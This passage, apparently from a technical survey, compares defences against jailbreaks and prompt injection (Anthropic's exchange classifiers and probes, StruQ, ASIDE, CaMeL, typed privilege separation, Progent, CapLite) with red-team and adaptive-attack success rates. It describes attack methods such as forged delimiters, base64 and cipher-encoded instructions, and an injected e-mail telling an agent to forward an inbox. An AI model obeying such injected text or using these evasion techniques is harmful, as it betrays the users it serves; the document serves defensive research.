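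*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safeguards to deal with this. The earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another that received only replies. The new "exchange classifier" checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches as the model writes. Later versions run a check that uses little compute on every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, that first check is a probe on the model's internal activity.

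Anthropic paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The costs below are relative to the earlier system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks per million attempts | Cost |
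|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

Too few attacks succeeded to show clearly that the last row is better than the two above it. At the exchange classifier's rate, about two of the 198,000 attempts would have succeeded, and one did. There is better evidence that reading both sides helps. The three newer systems together allowed eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, though the protected models and some of the questions changed between tests.

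In a month-long trial, Anthropic's final system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Broken-Token's accuracy figures allow a rate of 0.8%, but the two numbers measure different things because Anthropic's system looks for a few dangerous subjects and can let harmless base64 through.

No attack on the final system answered all eight questions in the required detail, but the guard may still be beatable. After a lot of work with automated tools, experts outside the paid programme found attacks that answered all eight in that detail against the system with two exchange classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for encoded text, and some of the complex ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested evaded Anthropic's classifiers.

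Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on outputs doesn't apply to a guard that reads both the prompt and the reply, but one of Ball and colleagues' theorems covers a filter that sees both and has more time than the model. However, the theorem defines harm in terms of a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter could solve in any reasonable time. That definition might fit a business plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee, but not dangerous instructions in base64.

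### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe can benefit from the model's own decoding. As the model processes a token, it produces a long list of numbers, a, and a simple probe turns these into a probability of harm:

probability = σ(w · a + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated a, so the probe needs very little extra computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other, which makes combining a probe with a classifier more effective.

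If the model has worked out what an encoded request means, some of that meaning should appear in its internal activations, where a probe can detect it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on five ciphers that a model couldn't read. It measured how often a probe scored a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes scored about 60%. After the model was taught the ciphers, the same probes scored as high as 98.85% without retraining.

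The probe fails mainly on text that the model can't understand either, which is a useful property in a guard. Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts doesn't cover probes, since it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals. In their construction, the model has to recover the hidden prompt before it can follow it, and a monitor could in principle look for the prompt at that point.

Zhang and colleagues' probe had partly learned to measure length, and a probe in a production guard could also rely on a clue that stops working on new kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes more generally that a successful probe shows that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. This limitation matters less for a guard than for a scientific explanation, because a guard can act on the information whether or not the model does.

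Testing a probe on new ciphers can show whether it has learned to detect harm or only to recognise familiar formats. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes probes for models that customers have fine-tuned, and tests them on ciphers left out of the probes' training. The researchers found that training one probe on the internal activity of many fine-tuned models was key to recognising new ciphers.

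The way a probe combines its scores can also affect whether it catches encoded text. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the score over all the tokens, which could dilute the signal from a short encoded passage in a long document. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens at a time. Both designs need access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a model through an ordinary API has to rely on the provider to run the probe.

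*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends using probes alongside input and output filters that can handle base64 and ROT13, because attackers can often get past text filters alone. This is sensible advice for jailbreaks, where the guard checks for dangerous content. Prompt injection is harder to catch because the same instruction, such as one to forward a file, may be acceptable from the user but not from a web page. The guard therefore has to identify who wrote the instruction as well as decode it.

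## Can a separation as firm as a parameterised query be built around a model?

Ordinary software around a model can stop untrusted text from triggering actions that the user didn't ask for, however an attacker words or encodes the text. But this protection limits what the system can do. Nobody has built an equally firm separation inside a model, although training and design changes can make a model harder to mislead.

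### Can a model have two channels?

A parameterised query is secure because the database fixes the command before any user data arrives. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data to enforce. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, or highlight which text is data, but in David C's view these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

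The post compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Developers should therefore limit the damage a confused model can do, and avoid using one where they can't accept the remaining risk.

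Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives a reason why data and control may be harder to separate in a model than in earlier systems. Telephone companies stopped callers from manipulating the network by whistling control tones when they moved the control signals to a separate channel, under a standard adopted in the 1980s. But a model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does. If a user asks for a reply to a letter, the letter has to influence the reply. Schneier still expected that a researcher would someday find a way to separate data from control.

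Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, start from the same history but are more hopeful. They group prompt injection with SQL injection and the telephone whistle because in all three, control and data travel over the same channel. Databases solved the problem by taking the two as separate inputs. Perhaps models fail because developers give them one string and train them to follow instructions anywhere in it. A model without instruction training isn't susceptible to prompt injection, so the susceptibility is learned, and different training might teach models to follow instructions from only one input.

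David C's point about next tokens doesn't rule out such a separation, because a network that only predicts tokens can still learn to predict different things after trusted and untrusted text. But the same network processes both, and the distinction it learns will have some error rate, so an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the separation has to be enforced outside the model. It cites measurements showing that current models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart, even after careful prompting or fine-tuning. These measurements don't prove that no future model will do better. The stronger argument, which doesn't depend on them, is that the system can stay safe even when the model fails if ordinary code decides which actions are allowed.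 David C recommends the same kind of safeguard, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from the model itself.

### Training a model to obey one channel

StruQ combines an ordinary program, called the front end, with a specially trained model. The front end takes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data separately, then marks them off with reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one match can create another. For example, removing "cat" once from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

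The training starts from a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Half of the examples are ordinary. In most of the rest, the data ends with a second instruction taken from another example, sometimes after forged delimiters and a fake reply. The target answer in these examples follows only the developer's instruction.

If the task is to translate a letter that ends with an added question, a faithful translation would include the question. The target answer leaves it out, so the model may learn to drop such text instead of treating it as data. Tests that reward a model for ignoring part of a document have the same problem, as an earlier section described.

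Chen and colleagues tried to make two 7B models print a particular word, using 208 sample tasks. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Forged delimiters and reply | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same, in Chinese | 66% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same, in Spanish | 50% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
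| The same, in base64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. The front end guarantees that an attacker can't put a reserved token into the data. The training comes with no guarantee, and the last two rows show how much of the security depends on it. Narisetty and colleagues report that other researchers later got adaptive attacks past StruQ 80% to 100% of the time on one benchmark and nearly every time on another.

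### A different representation for data

A model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before it does anything else. Normally a word has the same embedding in the developer's instruction as in a stranger's e-mail, and the model has to work out from context which it is reading. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give the two cases different embeddings. Their method takes the numbers for a data token in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). With only four numbers, it would look like this:

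```
word in an instruction    ( 3,  1,  2,  5)
same word in data         (-1,  3, -5,  2)
```

The surrounding software decides which text to rotate. An e-mail program, for example, would label every incoming message as data. Nothing typed in a message can undo the rotation, so an attacker has no delimiter to forge.

Zverev and colleagues used ASIDE to train six models on ordinary examples, with no attacks. They then added an extra, unrelated instruction to either the instruction part of the prompt or the data. A model scored well if it followed the extra instruction in the instruction part but not in the data. Compared with the same models trained to rely on delimiters, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in the quality of answers.

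It also reduced successful attacks, though far from completely. On one benchmark of injections in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set of attacks taken from the StruQ tests, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but results varied widely between models. The rate for Mistral 7B fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, and for Llama 3.1 8B only from 43.3% to 41.3%.

The Llama result is the most telling for this dispute. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activity, and from the first layer it could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly. The model therefore had the information that David C says models lack, yet it still followed about as many of those injected instructions as before. Labelling data gives a model a better basis for ignoring instructions in it, but doesn't force the model to do so. The label does have some effect, since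 an ASIDE model obeyed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings of an instruction.

### Does either method hold when the data is encoded?

The base64 row in the StruQ results doesn't show whether the training carries over to encoded instructions, because the attack also failed on the undefended models. Those models probably couldn't read base64, like the other small models in the tests described earlier. When the instruction was translated into Chinese or Spanish, the undefended models understood it and often followed it, but the StruQ models never did, so the training carried over to at least one kind of rewriting. However, the test used a single short instruction, and resistance to translated instructions may not extend to ciphers.

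The main ASIDE results do not report encoded data separately. In principle, the rotation covers a base64 string as well as English, because it applies to every data token. A model that writes out the decoded text before answering is a harder case. In StruQ's format, that copy would come after the marker that opens the response, outside the section whose instructions the model was trained to ignore. With ASIDE, the developer would have to decide whether to rotate tokens that the model wrote. Zverev and colleagues limited their work to single exchanges, in which the roles are clear. Testing either method on a model that reads base64 well and reasons at length would show whether the decoded copy weakens the separation in practice.

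### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, doesn't require any model to recognise an injection. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which looks roughly like this:

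```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's e-mail address", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow",
           body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

Suppose the e-mail contains an instruction in Morse code to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model might decode the instruction and try to obey it, but it has no tool to forward anything, and the program has already been written. It can still do harm by returning the stranger's address instead of Bob's, which Willison's original design didn't prevent.

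CaMeL also checks the values. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Here the address came from an e-mail, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. A policy then allows or denies each tool call based on the tags. In Willison's example, the assistant may send mail to a known address but has to ask the user about an unfamiliar one.

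This is close to a parameterised query. The program corresponds to the prepared statement, and the address is a value that the interpreter fills in later. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states formally that changing data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted. In the example, nothing in the e-mail can alter the subject or the body of the reminder. This holds whether the e-mail is in English, Morse code or a new cipher, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the quarantined model understands.

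CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for agents. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within the threat model. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL reduces task completion much more with smaller models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 open models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Without an attack, it completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. Many of the small models couldn't write the programs CaMeL needs, and one failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, and the difference between the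 results for larger and smaller models supports that.

### What fits through a number

In CaMeL, the privileged model never reads what the quarantined model found. This seriously limits tasks such as fixing a reported bug, where the privileged model has to know what the report describes. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let some information through, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

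Imagine an assistant that picks a restaurant. The quarantined model reads each review and fills in a form for the privileged model. One reviewer has added "SGkh", the base64 for "Hi!" from the first section:

```
review                  Lovely soup. SGkh
score, 0 to 10          8
best dish, from a list  soup
comment, free text      Liked the soup. Also writes "Hi!"
```

The score can take only 11 values, so it conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Specifying a single letter of the alphabet takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a greeting can't fit into the score however the reviewer encodes it. The best dish is a word that the developer chose, so the reviewer can influence which word reaches the privileged model but can't add one. The comment field has no such limit, so the quarantined model could decode the greeting and pass it on, as it did here, or copy "SGkh" unchanged for the privileged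 model to decode.

The limit on size matters as much as the type. In the first section, "Hi!" became the numbers 72, 105 and 33, so a long enough list of numbers can spell any sentence, and GPT-4 could already read text in that form in 2023. If a form has k fields with n options each, it can carry

k × log₂ n bits

A list of ten scores from 0 to 10 could carry about 35 bits, enough for seven letters, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. They also write that whole numbers can't represent an instruction, which is true only if the numbers have a maximum. The three bytes of "Hi!" can be written as the single number 4,745,505, and a larger number could hold a longer message. Their shopping agent accepts only scores from 0 to 10, which avoids this problem.

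They built three agents and compared each with an undefended version:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent lost nothing because its task fits the method well. The quarantined model turns an e-mail into a list of suggested times, and a week has a limited number of one-hour slots. If the agent needs a description of the meeting for the calendar, ordinary code copies it there without passing it to the privileged model.

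A bug report is much harder to reduce to a form. The quarantined model chooses one of about 50 categories of bug and gives the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner without access to the report then writes three possible repairs, and a judge with access to it returns only the number of the best one. Even so, the defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the explanations in the original reports, which the form can't convey.

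Other researchers have used similar restrictions. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier defence for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defence hides untrusted parts of a web page, and a quarantined model can answer questions about them only with true-or-false values, numbers, fixed choices or dates.

### Attackers who adapt

Many defences looked strong because researchers tested them only on attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences this way, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and more than 95% against spotlighting. All twelve relied on the model or on a detector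 to resist or recognise the attack.

Repeated attempts help attackers even when a single attempt seldom works. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently. A 63% success rate is still far too high for an agent that can send money.

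Newer models resist known prompt injections much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then tested a more capable automated attacker. It reliably got models to follow instructions in a tool's output, including models that had seemed robust, and every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker improved.

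The instructions in that test were mostly harmless, such as recording a health measurement when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The results therefore don't show how often a real theft would succeed, but they are good evidence that even the most robust models tested still confuse data with instructions.

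Defences outside the model have had less adaptive testing. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of permissions. On a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote for Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They ran each test three times, with similar results.

They acknowledge that the test was limited. They used one weak model, eight user tasks in each of three applications and one kind of handwritten adaptive attack. In one application, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The low figure may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent.

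Xu and colleagues found a more specific weakness. In Progent, ordinary code enforces the permissions, but a language model writes them. In CapLite, the researchers' own defence, fixed rules derive the permissions from the descriptions of the tools. The agent has to choose all its actions before it reads anything untrusted, and every recipient, amount or destination has to match something in the user's request exactly. These are the averages over the 15 models:

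| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Within one family of models, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models got larger. The larger models followed injected instructions more readily, and the permissions they wrote didn't make up for it. Moving the check into ordinary code is therefore not enough if a fallible model still writes the permissions that the code enforces.

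Some of the security in this comparison comes from agents doing very little. With one model, CaMeL let no attacks through, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks. Inaction alone doesn't explain why CapLite let no attacks through, because some succeeded when parts of it were removed. In a smaller test with 7,432 attacks, 53 succeeded when the agent could add actions after reading untrusted text, and 106 succeeded without the check on recipients and other values.

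Xu and colleagues used four kinds of attack, none of which involved encoding. This shouldn't matter for CapLite's check, because a stranger's address that a model decodes from base64 still doesn't match anything in the user's request.

### What the user gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". An agent that can do anything a user might ask must be able to change its plans in response to what it reads, and an injection can exploit that ability.

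Such a separation limits a system most when untrusted text has to decide what happens next. If someone asks an assistant to carry out whatever a colleague requests in an e-mail, a program written before the e-mail is read cannot contain the right steps. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in the area. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

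Developers also have to write the policies and label every source of text correctly. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes in a stranger's message can give an instruction in it the user's full authority. Small leaks can also remain. The CaMeL paper shows that an attacker could sometimes infer private information, for example from whether a program stopped with an error.

### Wrong data, handled correctly

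A parameterised query doesn't check whether the address it stores is correct. Similarly, a restaurant owner who writes 50 glowing reviews can raise the scores that the assistant receives without injecting anything. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent such deception. A false bug report could also send the defended agent to the wrong file, and the form would pass on the wrong line numbers without raising an error.

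Free text is the hardest output to secure, because people also act on what they read. CaMeL can stop a poisoned document from triggering an e-mail, but not from producing a misleading summary, and preventing that is outside its stated aims. CapLite controls who receives a message, but the model chooses the wording. One AgentDojo attack aims only to put a particular sentence in the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left it out of their count of successful attacks because it involves no action for CapLite to block, and they state that CapLite doesn't defend against it.
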